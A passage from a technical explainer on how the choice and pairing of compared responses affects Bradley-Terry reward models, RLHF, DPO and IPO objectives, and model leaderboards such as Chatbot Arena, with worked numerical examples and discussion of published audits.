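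Voting theorists call ranking by average wins the Borda rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that it tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that divide opinion. This can be a good way to reach a compromise, but critics object that it rewards blandness. The running example shows a different weakness. B wins with the equal mix because it easily beats C, a flawed copy of B, not because it is a compromise between A and C.

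### When pairs aren't independent

The link with average wins depends on independent draws. With any other pairing rule, each response's predicted wins still match its actual wins over its comparisons, but different responses face different opponents. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a response with a score of 2 meets only an opponent with the same score, while a response with a score of 1 meets only an opponent with a score of −1. The first response wins 50% of its comparisons and the second wins 88%. A reward model can still rank them correctly if other comparisons connect the two, but ranking by share of wins would put the worse response first.

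If annotators don't follow the model, extra comparisons of one pair can change the order of another. Suppose a collector starts with equal numbers of the three comparisons in the running example, then adds B–C pairs until they make up 80% of the data. This could easily happen if the collector makes many copies of essay B with mistakes added. The new comparisons contain no information about A, but B's lead over A rises from 0.22 to 0.64.

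Combining several people's votes into one label also changes the fitted reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers often replace the annotators' votes with the majority's choice. If that label always matches the majority choice in the whole population, the reward model ranks responses by how many others they beat head to head, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. For example, if response A beats both B and C, it ranks first among the three.

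Real panels are small, so they fall somewhere between the two rules. With an equal mix and a majority vote of three independent annotators, A beats each of the others 64.8% of the time and B beats C 99.3% of the time. B still has the higher average-win score, 0.615 to A's 0.599. With panels of five, A leads by 0.622 to 0.605, so adding two annotators per pair would change which response the reward model scores highest.

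### Near-duplicate responses

Even when a collector compares all the responses to a prompt equally often, the fitted ranking can depend on how many versions of each answer the collection contains. Suppose there are two copies of A, two of B and one of C. Uniform sampling from these five responses picks A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%. A's average-win score is then 0.56 and B's is 0.55, so A leads by about 0.04 in the fitted scores. With the extra copies removed, B leads again.

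Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, which the model rewords, reorders or lengthens. Developers can find and merge exact copies, but it's harder to decide whether two paraphrases count as the same answer. The number of versions of each answer may then depend more on how the collector sampled and filtered the responses than on what people want.

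Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turn this into a formal requirement. A fitting method is robust to approximate clones if adding a response very similar to an existing one barely changes any of the scores, and the two responses get nearly equal scores. They assume there are enough labels to know every preference probability, so the extra labels that come with a new response add no useful information. They prove that the standard method, Bradley-Terry fitting with a small penalty on large scores, doesn't meet this requirement.

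Their remedy gives less weight to responses that have close neighbours. It places every response in a space where similar texts are close together, such as the space of a language model's numerical representations. A response's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. The method then multiplies each pair's loss term by the weights of both responses.

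For example, suppose three responses are at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square. Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last response at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The last response's weight drops to 0.025, and the near-copy gets 0.395. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones and that it ranks responses by a weighted average of their wins.

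They also tested the weighted method on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions featuring food, art or romance, and simulated three types of annotator who cared about these topics to different degrees. The researchers trained reward models on one dataset with extra near-duplicates and one without. Adding the near-duplicates changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard method, but barely changed the three topics' average scores under the weighted method.

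This shows that the problem can occur with real text, but not how common it is. Procaccia and colleagues note that ordinary answers to this prompt might not fall into such distinct groups. In real datasets, most responses appear in only one comparison, so their preference probabilities are unknown. Procaccia and colleagues suggest treating each group of similar responses as a single response, which would give each group more comparisons than its individual responses have.

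The guarantee also assumes that people feel nearly the same about similar texts. B and C break this assumption because they are almost the same essay, but 95% of annotators prefer the one without the mistake. A method that measures similarity by wording could treat B and C as near-copies and give each half the weight of A. With weights of 0.5 for A and 0.25 each for B and C, B would still win, by 0.5625 to 0.55, because C would have more than two-ninths of the weight.

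The standard method compares each response with whatever responses the collector sampled. Weighting by distance instead compares it with something closer to an even spread over all possible texts, which may include many answers that no model would write. The weighted method is most useful when the number of duplicates is an accident of data collection. If the duplicates come from a deployed model that gives the same answer most of the time, a developer may want that answer to count for more.

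### When separate generators write the winners and losers

In strong-against-weak data, where the strong model's response always wins, let p₊(y) be the probability that the strong model writes response y and p₋(y) the probability that the weak model does. If they write independently, the chance of a record in which y beats y′ is p₊(y) p₋(y′). The odds of y beating y′ are therefore

p₊(y) p₋(y′) / [p₊(y′) p₋(y)]

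This is the ratio of p₊/p₋ for the two responses, which is exactly the form that the Bradley-Terry model requires. The score is

r(y) = log[p₊(y) / p₋(y)]

plus an arbitrary constant. Pukdee and colleagues call the condition positive–negative conditional independence, because the winner and loser are independent once the prompt is fixed.

Suppose the strong model writes responses X, Y and Z with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the weak model writes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

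| | Strong model | Weak model | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.10 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.61 |

X beats Y in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of records and loses to it in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, so X wins 75% of the records containing both. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of 1.10 gives the same 75%. The model fits these data perfectly, but nobody has judged any of the responses. The scores describe which model is more likely to have written each response. If Z were an excellent answer that the strong model seldom gave, it would still get the lowest score.

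A reward model can learn a strong preference from a trivial difference in style. In the earlier example, the strong model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the weak model 30%. If the responses differ in no other way, the same formula gives a score of log(0.8/0.3) = 0.98 to a response with bullet points and log(0.2/0.7) = −1.25 to one without. The reward model then predicts that people would prefer the response with bullet points 90% of the time.

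The strong model may also be the weak one after RLHF. If training reached its optimum, the log ratio of the two models' probabilities is r/β plus a constant, where r is the reward used in training and β is the weight of the KL penalty. A reward model trained on their outputs would then learn that reward, including any mistakes in it.

Independence between the winning and losing responses is sufficient for a Bradley-Terry fit, but not necessary. If a dataset contains only comparisons between X and Y, the winner determines the loser, yet a Bradley-Terry model can fit any preference probability for that pair. More generally, when people label pairs according to the Bradley-Terry model, the winners and losers usually depend on each other.

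Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence as a warning sign, for instance when the collector makes the preferred response by editing the rejected one. This is a reasonable prompt to look more closely, but it can't establish whether the model fits. Dependence may be harmless, and a labelling rule that ignores people's preferences can produce independence.

### The cost to users

A reward model that chooses the wrong compromise does little harm if users like it nearly as much as the best one. To measure the harm, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. The probability that a user prefers a response with utility u to one with utility v is σ(s(u − v)), where s (β in the paper) measures how reliably people choose what they like. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio, with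 unlimited data, of the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves.

Some loss is unavoidable because different groups can produce the same votes. If each user makes one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ)/(1 − e⁻ˢ)

when there are many responses. If people choose the best possible response over the worst 99% of the time, s is about 4.6 and this limit is about 2.34. In the worst case, then, users get less than half the average utility they could have had.

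When the model can move any distance from its starting point, RLHF picks the response with the highest average-win score. Its distortion is then at most the square of the limit above, or about 5.5 when s is 4.6. Gölz and colleagues also prove that this distortion is always worse than the limit.

The danger is much greater when the model has to stay close to the reference model and μ is very different from the reference model's outputs. The following example, based on their proof, uses s = 4.6 and three possible answers.

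| | Share of users | Plain answer | Niche answer | Excellent answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's utility | 96% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority's utility | 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | – | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Suppose a much stronger model wrote the excellent answer, and the model in training can write only the plain and niche answers. Users who compare those two directly prefer the plain answer 70% of the time. But suppose 99% of the responses drawn for comparison are the excellent answer, with the rest split equally between the other two. The niche answer beats the excellent one 4.9% of the time, because a minority of users favor it, while the plain answer does so only 4.6% of the time. Comparisons with the excellent answer dominate the fit, so the niche answer gets a higher score than the plain one.

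With a weak enough penalty, RLHF then trains the model to give the niche answer almost every time, and average utility is about a fifth of what it could be. In a similar example with s = 10, average utility is more than 600 times lower than it could be. Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss grows exponentially with s. They also note that the collector doesn't need to favour the excellent answer deliberately, because many copies of it in a uniformly sampled dataset would have the same effect.

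If the collector can choose pairs by any rule instead of drawing both responses independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit, even for a fixed s. This should concern developers because many real datasets break independence by pairing responses from different models, or the best and worst of many samples. But this is a worst-case result and doesn't show that those particular rules cause large losses.

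Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues propose, avoids these extremes. It uses the preference model to look for a language model that no other permitted model beats more than half the time. In the running example, with no constraint on how far it can move from the reference model, that model always answers A under any comparison distribution, because A beats both alternatives. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the unavoidable limit, even when the model must stay close to the reference model and the collector chooses pairs by some other rule, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing.

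There is little evidence so far on how the two methods compare in practice. In a summarisation test with PaLM 2 as the judge, one version of Nash learning beat an RLHF-trained model about 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that this doesn't show their method is better, because Nash learning relied on a learned preference model and RLHF on a learned reward model, and the two models could differ in quality.

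The bounds also depend on comparing one person's utility with another's. A developer can't do that from the labels, so they can't calculate the distortion of a real dataset. They can check whether μ is close to the reference model's output distribution. If it is, the dataset doesn't have the mismatch in the example above. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion of RLHF can be when the two distributions are the same.

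## Pair selection in model leaderboards

Public leaderboards fit the same Bradley-Terry model to whole AI models instead of single responses. Each AI model gets one score, and the operator decides how often each pair is compared. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a free website that opened in April 2023 as an academic project. It later became a company called LMArena, which is now named Arena. In February 2026, Arena reported a total of more than 5 million votes.

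### From votes to ranks

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) describes the original design. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two models whose names the site hides. The visitor can keep chatting before voting for one of the models, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the names only after voting. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on more than 50 models, and 77% of the conversations were in English.

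Visitors choose the prompt but not the pair. The site first favoured pairs of similar strength, because their order was the most uncertain. Chiang's team then developed a rule that picks each pair in proportion to how much one more vote would narrow its confidence interval:

P(pair) ∝ √(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of battles the pair has had and v is the estimated variance of its results. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 battles is about eight times as likely to be selected as one with 400.

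This rule makes some pairs much more common than others. To compensate, Chiang's team divides each battle's term in the Bradley-Terry loss by the probability of choosing that pair, which weights the fit as though every pair had met equally often. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, as Huang, Shen and colleagues explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025).

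The site then converts the scores to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of battles, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%.

Each score also has a confidence interval. The original method for calculating it works even if voters' preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. But the interval covers only the uncertainty from the limited number of votes, not how far the score would move if the pairs had different weights.

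Since November 2025, the leaderboard has given each model a raw rank, which is its position by score, and a rank spread, which runs from its best possible rank to its worst. Arena calculates the best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of the model's own.

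| Raw rank | Score | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,510 | 1,505–1,515 | 1–2 |
| 2 | 1,503 | 1,498–1,508 | 1–3 |
| 3 | 1,498 | 1,493–1,503 | 2–3 |
| 4 | 1,480 | 1,475–1,485 | 4 |

Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. The first and third models tie by that definition, even though their intervals don't overlap.

### A weak opponent can decide first place

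Let A, B and C from the running example stand for models. A wins 60% of its battles against each of the others, and B wins 95% of its battles against C. If each pair has met 1,000 times, B leads A by about 39 points because B beats C so often.

Suppose the platform now retires C and continues to compare only A and B, while the models and the voters' preferences stay the same. A and B have equal scores once voters have compared them 1,750 times in total, and A leads by 26 points once that total reaches 3,000.

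Reweighting prevents this switch. If the three pairs always count equally, B stays 39 points ahead however often it meets A. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena adopted an improved reweighting scheme in July 2025 that gives less weight to common kinds of battle. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, claims that scores therefore "remain unbiased" whatever the sampling probabilities.

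That claim is reasonable if the target is the score with all pairs weighted equally, but that score depends on which models have taken part. If C had never entered, A would lead B by 70 points. Retiring C doesn't remove its influence, because Arena keeps the battles of retired models in the calculation. In a pool of 243 models that had all met, equal weighting would give the battles between the top two the same weight as those between the leader and the weakest model.

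Reweighting also makes scores less precise. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 battles are between A and B, 500 are between A and C, and 500 are between B and C. Weighting the three pairs equally counts each A–B battle 0.37 times and each of the others 6.67 times. By the usual approximation, the resulting scores are about as precise as scores from 2,200 evenly spread battles. Arena reported wider intervals and more ties after the change.

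### Unequal sampling and retired models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited about 2 million Chatbot Arena battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

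In a sample of battles from early 2025, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles. The highest daily share for a single model was 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for the startup Reka.

In its reply, Arena confirmed that it showed the best models more often, regardless of provider, to improve users' experience. It added that the biggest labs often have several of the best models. This may explain much of the difference, but it also means that a model's past success affects how much new data the platform collects about it.

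With suitable reweighting, unequal sampling mainly affects the precision of ratings. Suppose a site has 2,000 battles a day, with one model in 34% of them and another in 3.3%, and both face well-measured opponents of similar strength. After 30 days, the 95% interval would be roughly ±5 points for the first model's rating and ±15 for the second's.

More battles also give a provider more training data, because providers that connect their own models to the site receive every prompt sent to those models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined and 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models. The platform objected that an earlier figure of 8.8% for open models left out open-weight ones, and put the total at 40.9%. The audit's two categories add up to 38.6%, so little of this disagreement remains.

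Singh's team tested the value of Chatbot Arena data by fine-tuning models on mixtures with different shares of it. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark made from the site's prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge. The experiment suggests that training on the site's data helps with similar prompts, but it can't show how many points a model would gain with human voters.

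The audit also found that the platform had stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without notifying their providers. The official list of retired models had only 47. Open-weight and open-source models made up 64% of the unannounced retirements.

A retired model keeps a score based on the prompts, opponents and voters from when it was active. Comparing it with a newer model may depend on a chain of other models, each compared with the next. If the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit, each link can add an error. If no chain of comparisons connects the two, the votes don't determine the difference between their scores.

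### Testing many variants and publishing one

Providers can also test unreleased models on the site under codenames. Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google in the period before Meta released Llama 4. A provider could compare its variants' scores and publish only the best.

Picking the variant with the best score gives the provider a better model if the variants really differ in quality, but it also tends to favor a variant that happened to get favorable voters. Suppose 27 variants are identical and each gets 1,000 votes against well-measured opponents of similar strength. The standard error of each score is about 11 points, so the highest of the 27 scores will be about 22 points too high on average.

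New votes reduce the part of the chosen variant's score that is due to luck. If the variant gets another 3,000 votes and the platform pools them with the first 1,000, the expected error falls from 22 points to about 5.5. This error disappears only if the platform discards the votes that the provider used to choose the variant.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* uses a simulation to estimate the total advantage but reports the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the size of the gain depends on how much the variants are assumed to differ. Its own analysis found a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to what luck alone would produce and shrinks towards zero as votes accumulate. If the variants differ in quality, the total gain could be much larger, but some of it would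 reflect a model that voters really do prefer.

The researchers also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The platform pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, and the gap is only about one standard error. But a provider can exploit noise of this size by publishing only the higher-scoring copy. Two different versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

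The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh's team says only a few providers knew about it, and the team found no private models from academic labs. Arena says its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit variants if the site had capacity. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

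A separate problem is that the tested model may not be the one people can use. In April 2025, the platform criticised Meta for not making clear that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was a version customised for human preference (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). The platform promised to add the publicly available version and tighten its rules.

### How the rules have changed

Arena has since adopted some of the audit's recommendations. It now keeps a public list of models it has retired from battles. A provider that wants a score published before a model's release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical.

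Arena's current policy describes a public model's chance of appearing as "typically uniform", with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. An earlier version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), gave extra sampling of new and leading models as examples of these adjustments. The current version omits the examples, so readers know less about which models appear more often.

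For providers that had tested more than 10 variants at once, the platform had promised in its reply to the audit to label scores as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes. The rule it introduced in September 2025 covers every model first tested anonymously but sets no specific vote threshold. Arena marks such a model's score as "preliminary" until it has "enough fresh votes" after release.

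Providers can still test several variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately. The platform sets no public limit on the number of variants, although Singh's team had suggested a maximum of three at a time, and it doesn't require providers to publish every score. Each battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one.

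### One baseline or every opponent

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to compare every model with one fixed baseline. All the models answer the same prompts, so differences in prompts can't affect the ranking. This is an advantage over an arena, where each battle usually has its own prompt. But the choice of baseline can still determine which model ranks first, as the running example shows.

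| Opponent | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 40% | A |
| B | 60% | 50% | 5% | A |
| C | 60% | 95% | 50% | B |
| Each of the other two equally | 60% | 67.5% | 22.5% | B |

The last row is a round robin, in which every model plays every other. This avoids choosing a single baseline, but weighting all opponents equally is also a choice. A still finishes second even though it beats both of its opponents.

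A round robin can also reveal when a single score doesn't fit, because it includes loops of comparisons (A with B, B with C, C with A) that are missing when every model is compared only with a single baseline. *ELSPR* (2025), which proposes a way to clean the training data of judge models, reports that *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* tried six templates for the judge's instructions and that these did little to reduce non-transitivity.

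The drawback of a round robin is the number of comparisons it needs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used one to test baselines, with 22 models and 750 prompts, which took 173,250 comparisons, counting each pair once per prompt. Comparing every other model with a single baseline would take 15,750. Adding one more model would take 16,500 comparisons in the round robin and 750 with the baseline.

An arena can spread its battles over many opponents without covering every possible pair. It needs fewer votes this way because it uses the Bradley-Terry model to compare models that are rarely or never paired.

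### Two votes out of 57,477

When the top scores are close, a few votes can decide which model ranks first. Huang et al. looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Checking every possible set would take too long, so their method estimates each vote's effect on the gap between two models' scores, removes the most influential votes and refits the scores. Refitting confirms any change of leader the method finds, but the method may miss a smaller set that would also change the leader.

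| Dataset | Judge | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
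| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The two Chatbot Arena votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, one of two leading versions of GPT-4, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without these votes, it overtakes GPT-4-0125-preview. Surprising results matter more because a vote's influence on a score is proportional to the difference between the actual and predicted results. If a model is predicted to beat an opponent 95% of the time, a loss has 19 times the effect of a win.

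This is a worst-case test, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. It also used a public dataset much smaller than the live leaderboard's. The result mostly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were nearly tied, which overlapping intervals would also show. But in some datasets, Huang and colleagues found that removing a small fraction of votes ended a model's sole lead even when the intervals had identified it as the single leader.

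One proposed explanation for MT-bench's greater robustness is that experts judged carefully written questions. But MT-bench also covers only six models, and larger performance gaps between them could make its rankings equally robust. A better test of whether expert judges help would compare MT-bench with an arena whose top models are separated by similar gaps.

Deliberate manipulation is a more serious risk than unusual votes. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top ranks. In September 2025, Arena added a filter that removes votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. The filter could also remove votes from people with unusual tastes, so it would help to publish the ranking with and without the filtered votes.

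### What a leaderboard should publish

The most useful addition to a list of scores is a table of wins, losses and ties for every pair of models, including retired ones. Readers could then compare the observed win rates with those predicted from the scores. They could also choose which opponents to include and recalculate the ranking.

Monthly tables would show when the platform changed its sampling. They should also include the number of variants each provider tested privately, since that affects how much of the best score is likely due to luck. LMArena has released its ranking code and regularly shares some of its votes, but a sample can't reproduce the live ranking exactly. Publishing the full counts would let others reproduce a basic ranking exactly without revealing anyone's conversations.

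The mix of prompts also affects a model's win rate. Suppose a model wins 60% of coding battles and 45% of all others. If coding rises from 20% to 40% of battles, its overall win rate rises from 48% to 51%. Arena's mix shifted in this way in May 2026, when it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. These battles contain more coding and longer, harder prompts.

The new battles also introduced two biases. Voters favoured the model on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added terms to the Bradley-Terry model to correct for both. Readers would need separate results for the old and new kinds of battle to check this correction.

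Least is known about the voters. Arena's *FAQ* describes them as a global community of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of the site's votes, notes that this group changes over time. A model's score could therefore drop because of new voters rather than stronger rivals. A leaderboard could publish the number of voters each month, their countries and languages, and the share of votes cast by the most active 1%. An optional question about occupation would also let researchers check whether, for example, programmers and teachers rank models differently.

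## Training a model on the comparisons directly

Leaderboards use comparisons to rank finished models, but developers also use them to train models. Many train the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without a reward model. This training minimises a loss, but a lower loss doesn't always produce the higher win rate the developer wants.

### Two tests of a training objective

Zhang and Ranganath propose two tests. Let O(π) be the quantity that training is meant to increase (the negative of the loss, if training uses one) and φ(π) the win rate against a chosen anchor.

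- Correspondence: every improvement in the objective improves the win rate. If O(π) > O(π′), then φ(π) > φ(π′).
- Consistency: the model that maximises the objective also has the highest attainable win rate.

Correspondence matters throughout training, which moves in small steps and usually stops before the optimum, while consistency concerns only the optimum. Consistency here is a property of the objective, unlike the statistical consistency defined earlier, which describes what happens as the amount of data increases.

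A KL penalty weakens both properties, because a model can then improve on the objective by moving closer to the reference model even if its win rate falls. Correspondence then requires that any improvement in the objective raise the win rate or bring the model closer to the reference model. Consistency requires that the model that does best on the objective have the highest win rate of all models at least as close to the reference model. The table uses these weaker versions wherever the objective includes a penalty.

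| Objective | Correspondence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate itself | Yes | Yes |
| RLHF | If preferences follow Bradley-Terry | If preferences follow Bradley-Terry |
| DPO | No | If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the pairs cover every response and the model can represent the optimum |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | No | No |

A developer can optimise win rate directly by sampling one response from the model in training and one from the anchor, then using the estimated probability that the model's response is preferred as the reward for reinforcement learning. This method passes both tests trivially because its objective is the win rate.

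RLHF passes if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, because average reward is then the logit win rate plus a constant. If they don't, RLHF can favour the wrong response for the chosen anchor. In the running example, this happens if C makes up only 10% of the anchor but the developer fits the reward model to an equal mix of A, B and C, which favours B.

### How DPO's loss can fall while the model gets worse

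For each pair, DPO's loss depends only on how much training has changed the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Suppose a dataset compares only A with B, and the starting model writes A and B 49.5% of the time each and C 1% of the time. With β = 1:

1. Before training, the odds of A against B haven't changed, so DPO predicts that annotators choose A half the time. The loss is 0.693 per pair.
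2. Annotators actually choose A 60% of the time. The loss reaches its minimum, 0.673, when training has multiplied the odds of A against B by 1.5.
3. A model that writes A 59.4% of the time, B 39.6% and C 1% has these odds. So does a model that writes A 6% of the time, B 4% and C 90%.
4. Both models have the lowest possible loss. Against the starting model, the one that seldom writes C wins 51% of comparisons, and the one that mostly writes C wins 26%.

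A KL penalty would easily distinguish the two models, because their divergences from the starting model are 0.02 and 3.82. But DPO uses the penalty only to derive its loss and never calculates the divergence during training.

The network, not the dataset, determines where the remaining probability goes, because changing the network's weights to make one response less likely also changes the probabilities of others. A shift of 89 points towards C is extreme, but smaller shifts are plausible. Geng's team found that DPO sometimes lowered the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses, and the lost probability must go to responses outside the data.

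Collecting new pairs from the starting model would barely help, because that model almost never writes C. Drawing one response from the model as it trains and the other from the anchor would reveal the problem, since annotators would then see C often. But even with this kind of sampling, a better loss doesn't guarantee a better win rate. The earlier comparison of a cautious model with a bold one used it, and the bold model had a much better win rate but a worse loss.

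The mismatch remains because DPO's loss measures how well the model's probability ratios predict annotators' choices. Those predictions are right only at the optimum.

DPO also does not satisfy the weaker version of correspondence that allows for a penalty. Using the same preferences and starting model as in the bold and cautious example, Zhang and Ranganath compare a model that writes X, Y and Z with probabilities 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33 with one whose probabilities are 0.56, 0.43 and 0.01. The first model has the lower DPO loss, even though its win rate is about a percentage point lower and it is slightly further from the starting model.

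### When the model can't represent the optimum

DPO's optimum can also be wrong, even with unlimited labels from annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows this with three responses, here called best, middle and worst, whose true scores are 2, 1 and 0. The language model has only one adjustable number, θ, and writes the responses in the proportions

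middle : best : worst = e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1

The model starts at θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely. Raising θ makes the middle response more likely and the best one less likely. The table shows where DPO ends up with β = 1, depending on which pairs make up the dataset.

| Pairs compared | Best | Middle | Worst | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
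| Almost all best–middle | 51% | 19% | 31% | 1.20 |
| All three equally often | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |
| Almost all middle–worst | 9% | 67% | 24% | 0.85 |

Training on comparisons between the middle and worst responses raises θ, because this model can favour the middle response over the worst only by raising θ. This also makes the best response less likely. If the other two pairs are equally common, training leaves the model worse than it started once middle–worst pairs exceed about 65% of the data.

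RLHF with an accurate reward model can't lower the average score below the starting model's. Leaving the model unchanged incurs no penalty, so the optimum must score at least as high on average.

The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the dataset an extra adjustable number. Training adds this number to the response's score when predicting the label, and the developer discards it afterwards. Without limits, these numbers could fit all the labels and leave the model with nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore allows only score changes that would not affect RLHF's solution near the starting model.

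In the example, adding the same amount to the best and middle responses is such a change, because θ can only raise one score by lowering the other equally. With θ = −0.5, the model's own scores are 0.5 for best, −0.5 for middle and 0 for worst. Adding 1.5 to best and middle gives the true scores of 2, 1 and 0. AuxDPO can therefore fit every pair exactly and reaches θ = −0.5 however often each pair is compared, provided some comparisons link all three responses. If annotators compared only middle with worst, the extra numbers could account for the labels at any value of θ. The general proof also assumes a strong penalty that keeps the model close to where it started.

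Before preference training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. A better score from one dataset doesn't show that AuxDPO is less sensitive to pair counts. Retraining the model with each method on versions of UltraFeedback that over-represent different pairs would test this more directly.

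### Imitating only the preferred responses

A simpler method is to fine-tune the model on the preferred responses and ignore the rejected ones. Zhang and Ranganath give an exact formula for how much this can help when the starting model wrote both responses in each pair.

Let p(y) be the probability that the starting model writes y, and W(y) the average-win score of y against the starting model. Response y can appear in either position of a pair and wins with probability W(y), so its share of the preferred responses is 2p(y)W(y). A model that imitates them perfectly has a win rate against the starting model of

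Σ 2p(y)W(y) · W(y) = 2E[W²]

The average of W is 1/2, because the starting model wins half its comparisons with itself. Since E[W²] equals the variance of W plus the square of its average,

win rate = 0.5 + 2 Var(W)

With several prompts, the variance is an average over prompts.

In the running example, if the starting model writes A, B and C equally often, their average-win scores are 0.567, 0.617 and 0.317. The variance of these scores is 0.0172, so the win rate after training is 0.534. The trained model writes A 38% of the time, B 41% and C 21%. Always answering B would have a win rate of 0.617, so imitation achieves less than a third of the possible gain, even with unlimited data.

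The limit holds even when annotators agree completely. If a prompt had many equally likely responses and everyone ranked them in the same strict order, the average-win scores would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12, and the win rate would still reach only 0.667. If people like all of a model's responses equally, the model gains nothing, however varied the responses are.

Stricter filtering can raise the limit. If F(y) is the chance that response y passes the filter, averaged over its opponents and labels, the win rate for one prompt is

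0.5 + Cov(F, W) / E[F]

Suppose the developer keeps only pairs on which at least 90% of annotators agree, and trains on one annotator's choice from each. Only the B–C pairs remain, which are 22% of all draws. The trained model writes B 95% of the time and C 5%, and its win rate rises to 0.602.

But this filter removes A from the data. The trained model wins only 49% of comparisons against the anchor of 45% A, 45% B and 10% C. The developer also needs several labels per pair to measure agreement, and most datasets don't have them.

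### IPO and the choice of μ

Identity preference optimization (IPO) aims for the ordinary win rate, with μ as the anchor and a penalty for leaving the reference model:

Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢ μⱼ P(i ≻ j) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In practice, developers train on labelled pairs with the squared-error loss

(log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] − η/2)²

This loss is lowest when the preferred response gains a fixed amount, η/2, on the rejected one on a logarithmic scale. Conflicting labels partly cancel out. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the gain for A that minimizes the loss on that pair alone is 0.6 × η/2 − 0.4 × η/2 = 0.1η. When a pair has only one label, as most do, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gain grows, so DPO sets no such limit.

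When the collector draws both responses independently from μ, IPO's optimum is

πᵢ ∝ π_ref,ᵢ · exp(η Σⱼ μⱼ P(i ≻ j))

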